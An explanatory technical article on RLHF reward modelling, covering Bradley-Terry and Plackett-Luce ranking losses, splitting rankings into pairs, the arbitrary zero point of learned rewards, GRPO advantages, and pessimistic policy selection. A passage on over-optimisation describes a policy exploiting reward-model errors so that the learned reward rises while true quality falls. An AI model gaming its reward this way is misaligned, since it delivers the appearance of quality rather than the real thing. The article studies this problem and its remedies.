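# Learning rewards from rankings and balancing several rewards: K-wise maximum likelihood, SteerLM, weighted sums and max-min

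## From human comparisons to a trained language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities such as helpfulness or tone, where nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number meant to reflect how good the response is. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn high rewards.

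During that last step, the language model is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The policy is a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, and training shifts probability from some responses to others. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT. It is now one of several kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Others include imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics.

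### Collecting judgements

Training starts with a set of prompts and several responses to each, usually sampled from the model under development or closely related models. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became the template, used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and another 31,000 for reinforcement learning. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes the labelling step in that method, in which existing models produce K responses to a prompt and a human labeller ranks them from best to worst. When K = 2, the ranking is a single comparison.

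Labellers can also rate each response by itself, say from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). According to Lambert, common practice is to train on relative judgements and keep any ratings as extra information. Some projects have combined the two. Some early ones asked labellers how strongly they preferred one response, on an eight-point scale, then reduced the answer to a win or loss before training, which discarded the strength of the preference. The builders of the UltraFeedback dataset turned ratings into comparisons by pairing the top-rated response to each prompt with a randomly chosen worse one, which discarded the absolute level of quality.

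Comparisons don't record how good each response is, and this matters a lot. A labeller who picks response A over response B may think both are excellent or both are wrong.

### Fitting the reward model

A typical reward model is itself a language model with a small extra layer that reads the network's internal state at the last token (the last word or word fragment) and outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. To connect these numbers to human choices, developers nearly always use the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance that one response beats another a function of the difference between their rewards:

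$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and the probability climbs towards 1 as the gap grows. Fitting by maximum likelihood then means choosing the reward model's parameters so that the choices labellers actually made become as probable as possible. In practice that is the same as minimising, over all comparisons between a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, the average of

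$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose a reward model gives one answer 2.0 and another 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the first answer is $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$. If the labeller did prefer it, the loss is $-\log 0.82 \approx 0.20$. If the labeller preferred the second answer, the loss is $-\log 0.18 \approx 1.70$. The slope of the loss is also steeper in the second case (0.82 against 0.18), so the gradient on the two rewards is more than four times as large for the surprising label as for the expected one.

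In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models of 220 million to 3 billion parameters on comparisons of how helpful a chatbot's replies were. On held-out comparisons, the models picked the reply people preferred 67 to 69 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. These models are small by later standards, and some of the errors presumably reflect disagreement among the labellers. Still, a learned reward is a rough measure of human preference, and the policy is then trained against it for thousands of steps.

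### Why a learned reward has no natural zero

The Bradley-Terry formula contains only differences between rewards for the same prompt. Take any reward $r$ and add to it an amount $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

The added term $c(x)$ cancels, so $r$ and $r'$ have the same loss, the same accuracy on pairs and the same ordering of responses within every prompt, as *Poolwise* (2026) proves. No number of comparisons can distinguish them. A reward of 2.0 therefore does not mean "good", and a response that scores 2.0 on one prompt need not be better than one that scores 1.0 on another. Ratings do determine $c(x)$, because regression penalizes a model whenever its output differs from the rated level.

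Comparisons don't fix a reward's zero point, which does little harm when there is only one reward. It matters more with two separately trained rewards, because the zero for each prompt is set more or less by accident in each training run. Suppose one model scores responses A and B to the same prompt for helpfulness, and another scores them for harmlessness. The lower half of the table adds 5 to the harmlessness rewards of both A and B, which is consistent with the comparison data.

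| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum | Product | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A, harmlessness + 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| B, harmlessness + 5 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The sum puts A ahead by one point in both halves. The product and the minimum put B ahead in the upper half and A ahead in the lower half, although the responses and the labellers' preferences are the same. Eisenstein and colleagues had this problem when they combined several reward models for the same quality. They note that taking the minimum or the median is meaningless if each model has its own zero point. They added a small penalty during training that pushes the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, instead subtract the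 reward of a fixed reference response to the same prompt, so that zero means "as good as the reference".

The shift therefore doesn't change how a plain sum orders responses to one prompt, although the totals themselves, 3 or 8, are still meaningless. But the sum has a second problem, which comes from the unit rather than the zero. Under Bradley-Terry, a gap of one point always means a win rate of about 73 per cent. The size of a gap therefore reflects how consistently labellers prefer one response, not how much the difference matters to anyone. A quality on which labellers nearly always agree produces wide gaps and can outweigh a quality on which they often disagree.

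In an example from Wang and colleagues, one response beats the reference 90 per cent of the time on each of two qualities, while another beats it 99 per cent of the time on one quality but only 45 per cent on the other. Converting these win rates back into rewards relative to the reference gives 2.2 + 2.2 for the first response and 4.6 − 0.2 for the second, so both total 4.4. The sum therefore does not distinguish between an answer that does well on both qualities and one that loses to the reference more often than not on one of them. Whether that is a defect depends on what the developer wants, but most people probably don't expect it from adding up helpfulness and harmlessness.

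### Training the policy

With a reward model in hand, developers could simply push the policy towards the highest-scoring responses it can find. They almost never do so without a brake. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

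The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses to prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The second is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the instruction-following model that training started from. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses the policy produces. It is zero when the two models behave identically and becomes large when the policy often produces responses that the reference model would almost never produce. The number $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used such a penalty in 2026.

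This objective has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. For two responses to the same prompt it gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}\;\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

For the earlier pair, with its gap of 1.5, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 4.5 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 20 at $\beta = 0.5$. Any prompt-only term $c(x)$ cancels here too, so the arbitrary zero doesn't affect a policy trained on one reward or on a plain sum. Small differences at the top of the scale do affect it. Wang and colleagues calculate that going from a response that beats the reference 99 per cent of the time to one that beats it 99.9 per cent of the time raises the odds tenfold at $\beta = 1$, even though a human reader might barely notice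 the improvement and the reward model may be unable to detect it reliably.

Computing this ideal policy directly is infeasible because it would require a sum over every possible response. Training instead approaches it by repeatedly sampling responses, scoring them, and making those that score above a baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely. The difference between a response's score and the baseline is called its advantage, and the size of the advantage determines how much the response's probability changes.

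An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to predict the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, does without that network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares each with its siblings:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

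Suppose the policy writes four responses with rewards 7, 1, 1 and −1. The mean is 2, the standard deviation is 3, and the advantages are 1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1.00. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the update makes every token of the first response more likely and every token of the other three less likely. The two responses with reward 1 lose probability despite their positive reward because the advantage depends on how a reward compares with the others in the group. (Implementations differ in how they compute the standard deviation. Lambert's sample code uses a PyTorch function that by default divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$, which shrinks the advantages to 1.44, −0.29, −0.29 and −0.87.) The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used groups of 64, limited how strongly any one update could reinforce a change in a token's probability, and put the KL penalty directly into the training loss instead of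 subtracting it from the reward.

Subtracting the group mean removes the arbitrary zero, which suits a reward model trained on comparisons. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the unit, which is more debatable. If the four rewards had been 2.07, 2.01, 2.01 and 1.99, the advantages would have been exactly the same, so a group of near-ties changes the policy as much as a group with one clear winner. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore omit the division in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, arguing that it amplifies noise when rewards are finely graded. Lambert points to a drawback of omitting it. On a hard mathematics problem, a group with almost no variation may contain a single successful attempt among many failures, and that attempt is worth learning from.

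Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the policy's learned reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. It happens because the reward model only approximates human judgement, so strongly optimising the policy for reward leads it to produce responses that the reward model overrates.

Eisenstein and colleagues showed how much room there is for such errors. For each task, they trained 25 reward models of a given size on the same data, varying only the random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out examples. Yet in both tasks that used human comparisons, two models whose seeds differed from the start of training disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. When the researchers trained a summarisation policy against one of the models, disagreement between reward models grew, particularly when the KL penalty was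 weak. The penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from, but does not correct the reward model's mistakes.

The procedure so far takes one comparison at a time and produces one reward. But labellers often rank K responses together. A developer can either score the whole ranking with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, or split it into pairs and use the loss above. Developers also tend to want several things from a model, so they end up with m separate rewards that may conflict. Adding these rewards before GRPO's normalisation makes it harder to tell which reward a response earned. The remaining questions are how to turn a ranking into one reward and how to train one policy on all m rewards.

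## The likelihood of a whole ranking

A labeller can rank four responses to a prompt in 24 different orders, and nine responses in 362,880. To fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, a developer needs a probability for the order the labeller gave. The Plackett-Luce model defines this probability by treating the ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeller picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left.

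Write $r_k$ for the reward of the response in position $k$, where position 1 is the best. The chance of each pick is proportional to the exponential of the reward, so the first pick has probability $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+\dots+e^{r_K})$. The winner then drops out of the denominator, and the same rule applies to the rest. Multiplying the picks together gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

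With K = 2 there is only one pick, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_1}$ recovers the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

As with pairs, only differences between rewards matter, so longer rankings don't fix the zero point either.

The negative logarithm of the probability is the K-wise loss, which Tran, Phung and Venkatesh (2016), in *Choice by Elimination via Deep Neural Networks*, note that search-engine researchers use under the name ListMLE:

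$$\mathcal{L}_{K} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big(\log \sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j} - r_k\Big)$$

For the gradient, let $p_k(i)$ be the predicted probability that the labeller picks response $i$ at the $k$-th choice. Then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_K}{\partial r_i} = \sum_{k=1}^{\min(i,\,K-1)} p_k(i) \;-\; \mathbf{1}[i<K]$$

Each choice in which response $i$ was still available adds the probability of picking it to the gradient with respect to its reward, and the choice in which the labeller picked it subtracts 1. The last-ranked response never gets that subtraction. Training moves each reward against its gradient, so a negative gradient raises the reward.

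### Splitting the ranking into pairs

OpenAI did not use this loss for InstructGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt because this was a faster way to collect comparisons. The developers then split each ranking into its implied pairs, six for K = 4 and 36 for K = 9, and applied the Bradley-Terry loss to each:

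$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}} = -\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2}\sum_{i<j} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

The weight in front gives every prompt equal influence on the loss. Lambert explains that without it, prompts with more responses would contribute more loss simply because they generate more pairs. A nine-way ranking has six times as many terms as a four-way one.

The developers found that shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, because pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. Each response appears in K − 1 pairs, so with K = 9 the model can update on the same response eight times in one pass. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together as one batch element, which produces one joint update. Validation accuracy improved a lot, and training took less computation because the network processes each of the nine responses once, instead of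 processing 72 responses across 36 separate pairs. A batch of 64 prompts could hold up to 2,304 comparisons. Training for more than one pass still led to overfitting.

In a separate test, the developers split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4 per cent of preferences from labellers in the training groups and 69.6 per cent from labellers in the group left out. Labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, so the models had little room to improve.

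### One ranking under both losses

Suppose a reward model gives responses A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the labeller ranks them A, B, C. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. The probability of the ranking is

$$\frac{7.389}{11.107}\times\frac{2.718}{3.718} = 0.665 \times 0.731 = 0.486$$

and the K-wise loss is $-\log 0.486 = 0.721$. The pairs A–B, A–C and B–C have reward gaps of 1, 2 and 1, so their losses are 0.313, 0.127 and 0.313. These sum to 0.753, or 0.251 after InstructGPT's weight of one third.

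| Gradient on the reward of | K-wise loss | Pairwise loss, summed | Pairwise loss, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.335 | −0.388 | −0.129 |
| B | −0.024 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.359 | 0.388 | 0.129 |

The weight changes only the size of the step, so the summed column is the right comparison for the K-wise column. Both losses raise A and lower C. For A, the K-wise gradient is minus the predicted chance that A does not come first, which is 1 − 0.665 = 0.335. The pairwise gradient is minus the sum of the chance that B beats A (0.269) and the chance that C beats A (0.119), which is 0.388. The whole difference arises because the pairwise sum double-counts rankings in which B and C both beat A, which have a total probability of 0.053 under Plackett-Luce.

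B's reward is one point below A's and one point above C's, so under a pairwise loss the upward and downward pushes on B's reward cancel exactly. Under the K-wise loss, the upward push from beating C is the same (0.269), but the downward push from losing to A is smaller. It equals B's probability of being picked first, which is only 0.245 because C is also an option. The difference of 0.024 pushes B's reward up.

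The two losses differ more in longer rankings. For nine responses with equal rewards, roughly the situation at the start of training, the K-wise gradients are −0.89 for the first response, −0.25 for the fifth and +1.83 for the last. The summed pairwise gradients are symmetric, at −4, 0 and +4. The K-wise loss pushes the last response's reward down about twice as hard as it pushes the first one's up, because the labeller passed over the last response at all eight choices.

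The losses also assign different probabilities to the whole ranking. Multiplying the three pair probabilities for A, B and C gives 0.471, while Plackett-Luce gives 0.486. If the pairs were independent, about 13 per cent of the time they would form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which a ranking cannot contain. Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling rankings in R*, describe a remedy that Mallows proposed in 1957. It keeps the independent pairs but rescales the probabilities so that those of the possible rankings add up to one. This changes 0.471 to 0.539 in the example, and the rewards no longer have their Plackett-Luce meaning.

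InstructGPT's loss does no such rescaling. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes splitting a ranking into pairs in this way as fitting a misspecified Bradley-Terry model, since it treats dependent pairs as independent. Each pair on its own still follows Bradley-Terry exactly, because a Plackett-Luce ranking restricted to any subset of items is again Plackett-Luce with the same parameters (*Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, 2017). Splitting can therefore still recover the right rewards, but Zhu and colleagues prove that the whole-ranking likelihood does so with less variance when its assumptions hold.

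### What the ranking formula assumes

*Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026), which ranks optimisation algorithms rather than text, notes that modelling a ranking as a whole accounts for the dependence between its pairwise comparisons but requires an assumption about how rankings arise.

In Plackett-Luce, that assumption is Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of picking A over B are $e^{r_A - r_B}$ regardless of the other options. The axiom is useful for reward modelling because it lets a reward learned from one set of responses apply to any other set, and the K responses a labeller sees are a tiny sample of what the language model could have written.

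It is also often wrong. Fang and colleagues mention the best-known objection, the red bus–blue bus problem. A commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus. If the bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the formula cuts the chance of driving from a half to a third, though nothing about driving has changed.

Language models sampled repeatedly on one prompt can produce near-copies too. Suppose labellers are evenly split between A and B, and the third response is B with one word changed. Half the labellers then rank A first and half rank it last. A wins half its comparisons with each of the other two, so pairwise splitting gives all three responses the same reward. The K-wise fit is clearly worse here. It puts A about 0.25 below the other two, because a last place lowers a reward more than a first place raises it.

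Ragain and Ugander (2018), in *Choosing to Rank*, tested the axiom by keeping the repeated picks but replacing the softmax with choice models in which the odds between two options can depend on the other options. These models predicted held-out rankings better than Plackett-Luce in data on food preferences, elections, car races and search results. They predicted the top item about as well as Plackett-Luce, and the improvement came from the lower positions. None of these datasets included language model responses, so the size of the improvement may not carry over.

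Instead of picking the best response first, a labeller could build a ranking by discarding the worst response, then the worst of the rest. The natural formula makes the chance of discarding a response proportional to $e^{-r}$, where $r$ is its reward. For the rewards 2, 1 and 0, the order A, B, C has probability 0.486 either way, but only because the rewards are evenly spaced. Picking the best first gives B, A, C a probability of 0.216 and A, C, B a probability of 0.179. Discarding the worst first swaps these two probabilities and raises A's chance of coming first from 0.665 to 0.702. Ragain and Ugander cite a result of Luce's that, with three or more items, the two procedures agree only if all rankings are equally likely.

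The direction can matter in practice. Tran and colleagues trained neural networks to order web pages by relevance on a public Yahoo dataset of about 18,000 search queries. The worst-first loss scored 0.509 on expected reciprocal rank, a measure that depends mostly on getting the top results right, against 0.501 for Plackett-Luce. They argue that worst-first elimination concentrates effort on the best items, which are the last to compete. The difference is small but comparable to the spread among the top 20 entries in Yahoo's competition. This is evidence about search quality and doesn't show that people rank from the bottom up.

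**A race between responses.** The Plackett-Luce formula can also be derived from a race, without any picking. *Bayesian nonparametric Plackett-Luce models for the analysis of preferences* (2012) gives each item a random arrival time and ranks the items in order of arrival. The times follow exponential distributions, and a response with reward $r$ has rate $e^r$, so rewards of 2, 1 and 0 mean average times of 0.135, 0.368 and 1. The probability that a response arrives first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax. After the first arrival, the remaining waiting times have the same exponential distributions as at the start, so the same rule determines which of the remaining responses comes second.

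Taking minus the logarithm of an arrival time gives the reward plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. In this version, the labeller perceives each response's quality with some independent error and ranks the responses by perceived quality. This seems closer to what InstructGPT's labellers did at OpenAI, where they rated each response from 1 to 7 before ranking them. The shape of the noise matters because, according to *Leading the field* (2014), Plackett-Luce is the only model of this form with the same noise distribution for every item that satisfies Luce's axioms.

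*Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (Nagpal, 2025) uses the link between rankings and waiting times to criticise reward models. The Plackett-Luce likelihood is identical to that of the Cox proportional hazards model, which medical statisticians use to compare survival times. (Nagpal calls the connection relatively little known, but Turner and colleagues credit Allison and Christakis with using it in 1994.) In the race, proportional hazards means that while A and B are both still running, the odds that A rather than B arrives in the next instant stay constant.

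A polarising response violates this. Suppose half the labellers rank it first of three and half rank it last, while its two rivals are equally good. A reward $\log 2$ above the rivals' gives it the correct one-half chance of coming first, but only a one-in-six chance of coming last. No single reward can match both numbers. Pairwise splitting has a similar problem, since one reward per response cannot represent disagreement among labellers.

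### Ties and partial rankings

InstructGPT's instructions encouraged labellers to mark responses of similar quality as ties, and the developers dropped the ties from training. This is easy with pairs, because removing a tied pair leaves the others intact. The Plackett-Luce formula has no probability for a tie, since two exponential arrival times almost never coincide.

If the labeller had an order in mind but didn't record it, the developer can add up the probabilities of every strict ranking that fits. For A first with B and C tied, that is 0.486 + 0.179 = 0.665. If the labeller instead judged two responses equally good, the tie needs its own term. Turner and colleagues use an extension that gives the outcomes "A wins", "B wins" and "tie" the weights $e^{r_A}$, $e^{r_B}$ and $\delta\, e^{(r_A+r_B)/2}$ when two responses are compared. The parameter $\delta$ sets how common ties are, and two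 equally good items tie with probability $\delta/(2+\delta)$. In a taste test of six brands of chocolate pudding, the fitted $\delta$ was about 0.75, so two equally good puddings would tie about 27 per cent of the time. *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (2022) instead measures arrival times in whole steps, so that several items can arrive together. As the chance of arriving in any one step shrinks towards zero, ties disappear and the model approaches ordinary Plackett-Luce.

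Partial rankings need no extension. If the labeller ranks only the best $s$ of K responses, the product stops after $s$ picks:

$$P(\text{top } s) = \prod_{k=1}^{s} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

The unranked responses stay in every denominator, and their order among themselves does not affect the likelihood. With $s = 1$, the labeller names only the winner. If A wins in the running example, the loss is 0.408 and the gradients on A, B and C are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. Training lowers B's reward more than C's, although the labeller did not compare them, because the model gave B a higher probability of ranking first. Turner and colleagues warn that a top-$s$ ranking needs a different likelihood from a complete ranking of a subset. Unranked responses belong in the denominators only if the labeller saw them.

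Labelling only the winner wastes much of the benefit of showing many responses. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, studied how many rounds a learner needs to find a nearly best item when it chooses K items to compare in each round. If each round reveals only the winner, the required number of rounds grows at the same rate for any K, so by this measure showing ten items is no better than showing two. More candidates help, but the winner reveals less about each one. If each round reveals the top $s$ items in order, the number of rounds falls by a factor of about $s$. This exact factor probably doesn't transfer to reward models, because they must generalise to new text, whereas the learner in the study estimates a separate score for each of a fixed set of items.

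### Computing cost

*Learning-to-Rank at the Speed of Sampling* (Oosterhuis, 2022) lists how much computation common ranking losses require. The computation grows with the number of pairs for the pairwise loss, and with the number of items times the length of the ranking for ListMLE. Even the ListMLE figure is higher than necessary, because each denominator in the K-wise loss is the denominator for the next-lower-ranked response plus a single exponential. A program that starts from the last-ranked response and keeps a running total therefore needs only about K steps. Tran and colleagues use the same method for the worst-first loss.

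These differences matter for search engines, which rank hundreds of documents. They hardly matter for a reward model with K = 9, because nearly all the computation goes into running a network with billions of parameters (6 billion for InstructGPT's reward model) on each response. The K-wise loss needs the rewards of all K responses together, but InstructGPT's batching already provided that, so switching from pairs to the whole ranking would have added almost no computation.

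## When the ranking likelihood beats splitting into pairs

Switching from pairs to the whole ranking costs almost no computation, so the choice depends on which loss gives a better reward model from the same labels. Zhu and colleagues worked this out for a simplified reward model, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numbers describing the prompt and response, and $\theta$ holds one weight for each number. In a language model, $\phi$ would be the network's internal state just before its final layer, so fitting $\theta$ means training only the final layer. The theory covers only this case, although InstructGPT's developers trained the rest of the network too. It also assumes that labellers' rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly, with some true weights $\theta^*$.

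Under these assumptions both losses recover the true weights, given enough rankings of sufficiently varied responses. They differ in how much error remains after $n$ rankings. For large $n$,

$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta_{K}-\theta^*) \to \mathcal{N}(0,\ \mathcal{I}^{-1}), \qquad \sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta_{\text{pairs}}-\theta^*) \to \mathcal{N}(0,\ J^{-1} G J^{-1})$$

The matrix $\mathcal{I}$ is the Fisher information, the average curvature of the K-wise loss at the true weights. A sharply curved loss rises quickly as the weights move away from the truth, so the data determine them precisely. For the pairwise loss, $J$ is the average curvature and $G$ measures how much the gradient varies from one ranking to the next. Pairs from the same ranking depend on each other. If they were independent, $G$ would equal $J$ and the variance would simplify to $J^{-1}$. By a classical result in statistics, no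 well-behaved estimator has a smaller large-sample variance than $\mathcal{I}^{-1}$, so splitting rankings into pairs cannot give a smaller large-sample variance than the K-wise fit.

### How much information splitting loses

If three responses are equally good, A beats B half the time and beats C half the time. If those outcomes were independent, A would beat both a quarter of the time. But A comes first in a third of rankings, so it beats both a third of the time, and the second comparison partly repeats the first. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) points out that pairs with no response in common, such as A–B and C–D, have independent outcomes in the same Plackett-Luce ranking.

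When all K responses are equally good, a full ranking is worth $2(K-h_K)$ independent comparisons, each between two responses drawn at random from the same K, where $h_K = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K$. Splitting the ranking into pairs extracts the equivalent of $\tfrac{3K(K-1)}{2(K+1)}$ such comparisons, so the loss is the difference between the two.

| K | Pairs in the ranking | Worth in independent comparisons, K-wise | Worth in independent comparisons, split | Extra rankings needed when splitting |
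|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 3.7% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 | 6.5% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.34 | 10.80 | 14.3% |

So splitting a nine-way ranking into its 36 pairs gives about as much information as 11 independent comparisons, and the K-wise loss gives about as much as 12. The proportion of extra rankings that splitting needs, shown in the last column, approaches a third as K grows. It is somewhat larger when the responses differ in quality. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and a single weight that sets their spread, splitting needs 5.7 per cent more rankings instead of 3.7. These differences are modest, and at K = 9 splitting makes the typical error in a weight about 7 per cent larger.

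InstructGPT's pair weights, which the K-wise loss doesn't need, probably lose a little more. By the same calculation, the best weight for each pair is proportional to $1/(K+1)$, so it should halve between K = 4 and K = 9. InstructGPT's weight falls from 1/6 to 1/36, which gives long rankings too little influence.

Zhu and colleagues tested the prediction in a simulation with K = 4 and K = 9, using 10 to 500 rankings. They drew the three-dimensional features and the true weights from a normal distribution. The error of both estimators shrank as the number of rankings grew. The K-wise fit had the smaller error, and the gap was wider at K = 9. These results agree with the theory, but the simulated labellers presumably followed Plackett-Luce, so we can't tell from them how the estimators perform when people don't follow that model.

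Their guarantees for a finite number of rankings point the other way. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and leaving out a small regularisation term, the error of the K-wise fit is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{K^4\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\gamma^2\, n}}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\gamma$ depends on how large the rewards can get. The error here counts most in directions that the comparisons cover well. The bound for splitting has no $K^4$ and a more favourable $\gamma$. At K = 9 the extra factor multiplies the bound by 81.

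But the bound only limits how large the error can be, and Zhu and colleagues think it is high because their analysis of the K-wise fit is loose. They are very likely right. If the actual error followed the bound, longer rankings would make the fit worse, yet a developer could always discard all but two of the responses and do no worse than with pairs. Zhu and colleagues also consider only small K, since people struggle to compare many items at once. They cite a recommendation of no more than seven, which InstructGPT's nine-way rankings exceed.

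### A good fit can still train a bad policy

Zhu and colleagues' other main result applies whichever loss the developer uses. A greedy policy always gives the response with the highest fitted reward. They construct a problem with four possible responses in which this policy's expected reward stays at least 0.1 below the best achievable, however many comparisons it learns from.

For a simpler example, suppose labellers compare A with B thousands of times but A with C only once, and C's true reward is 1 below A's. C wins its single comparison with probability $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$. When it does, raising C's reward always makes the data more probable, so the fit sets it to the highest value allowed and the greedy policy picks C. The average loss from this error is about 0.27, and more comparisons of A with B don't reduce it. The fit still looks excellent on the data as a whole because C hardly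 appears there.

The remedy is pessimism, which means judging each policy by the lowest reward that is still consistent with the data. Zhu and colleagues first build a confidence set around the fitted weights:

$$\Theta = \Big\{\theta : \sqrt{(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)\,(\theta-\hat\theta)} \le f\Big\}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records which feature differences the labellers saw. For each compared pair, take the difference between the two feature vectors, multiply it by its own transpose, and average over all the pairs. The set is narrow in directions that many comparisons cover and wide in the others. The radius $f$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the small number $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible. The score of a policy is its lowest value over the set, which works out as

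$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi - v) \;-\; f\,\sqrt{(\bar\phi_\pi - v)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\bar\phi_\pi - v)}$$

where $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses. The first term is the fitted reward and the second is a penalty for poor coverage.

The reference vector $v$ is used because comparisons don't fix a reward's zero point. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). They differ only in the second feature, so comparing them gives no information about the weight on the first. Without a reference vector, the penalty on the first response grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks. With $v$ = (1, 0), the first feature cancels and the penalty is at most $f$. Their rule of thumb is to set $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data.

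In the example with A, B and C, let A be the reference and write the radius as $c/\sqrt{n}$. Each response's penalty is $c$ divided by the square root of the number of times labellers compared it with A. If they compared A with B 10,000 times and with C once, the penalty is $c/100$ for B and $c$ for C. If the confidence set contains the true weights, C's score cannot exceed its true value of −1. A's score is zero, so the policy does not pick C, even if C won its only comparison.

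The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, provided the comparisons cover the responses that the best policy would give, even if they don't cover the bad ones. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method improves on this rate by more than a constant factor. They also simulated their four-response problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times. The fitted weights converged, but only the pessimistic policy improved as they did. If C had been the best response, though, the pessimistic policy might well still have chosen A.

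Nobody can compute this confidence set exactly for a large neural network, whose features change during training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT's penalty for moving away from the original policy has a similar effect, and they offer their theory as a reason for including it. They also list methods from offline reinforcement learning, such as Conservative Q-Learning, that give low values to actions that are rare in the data. Another option is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their rewards.

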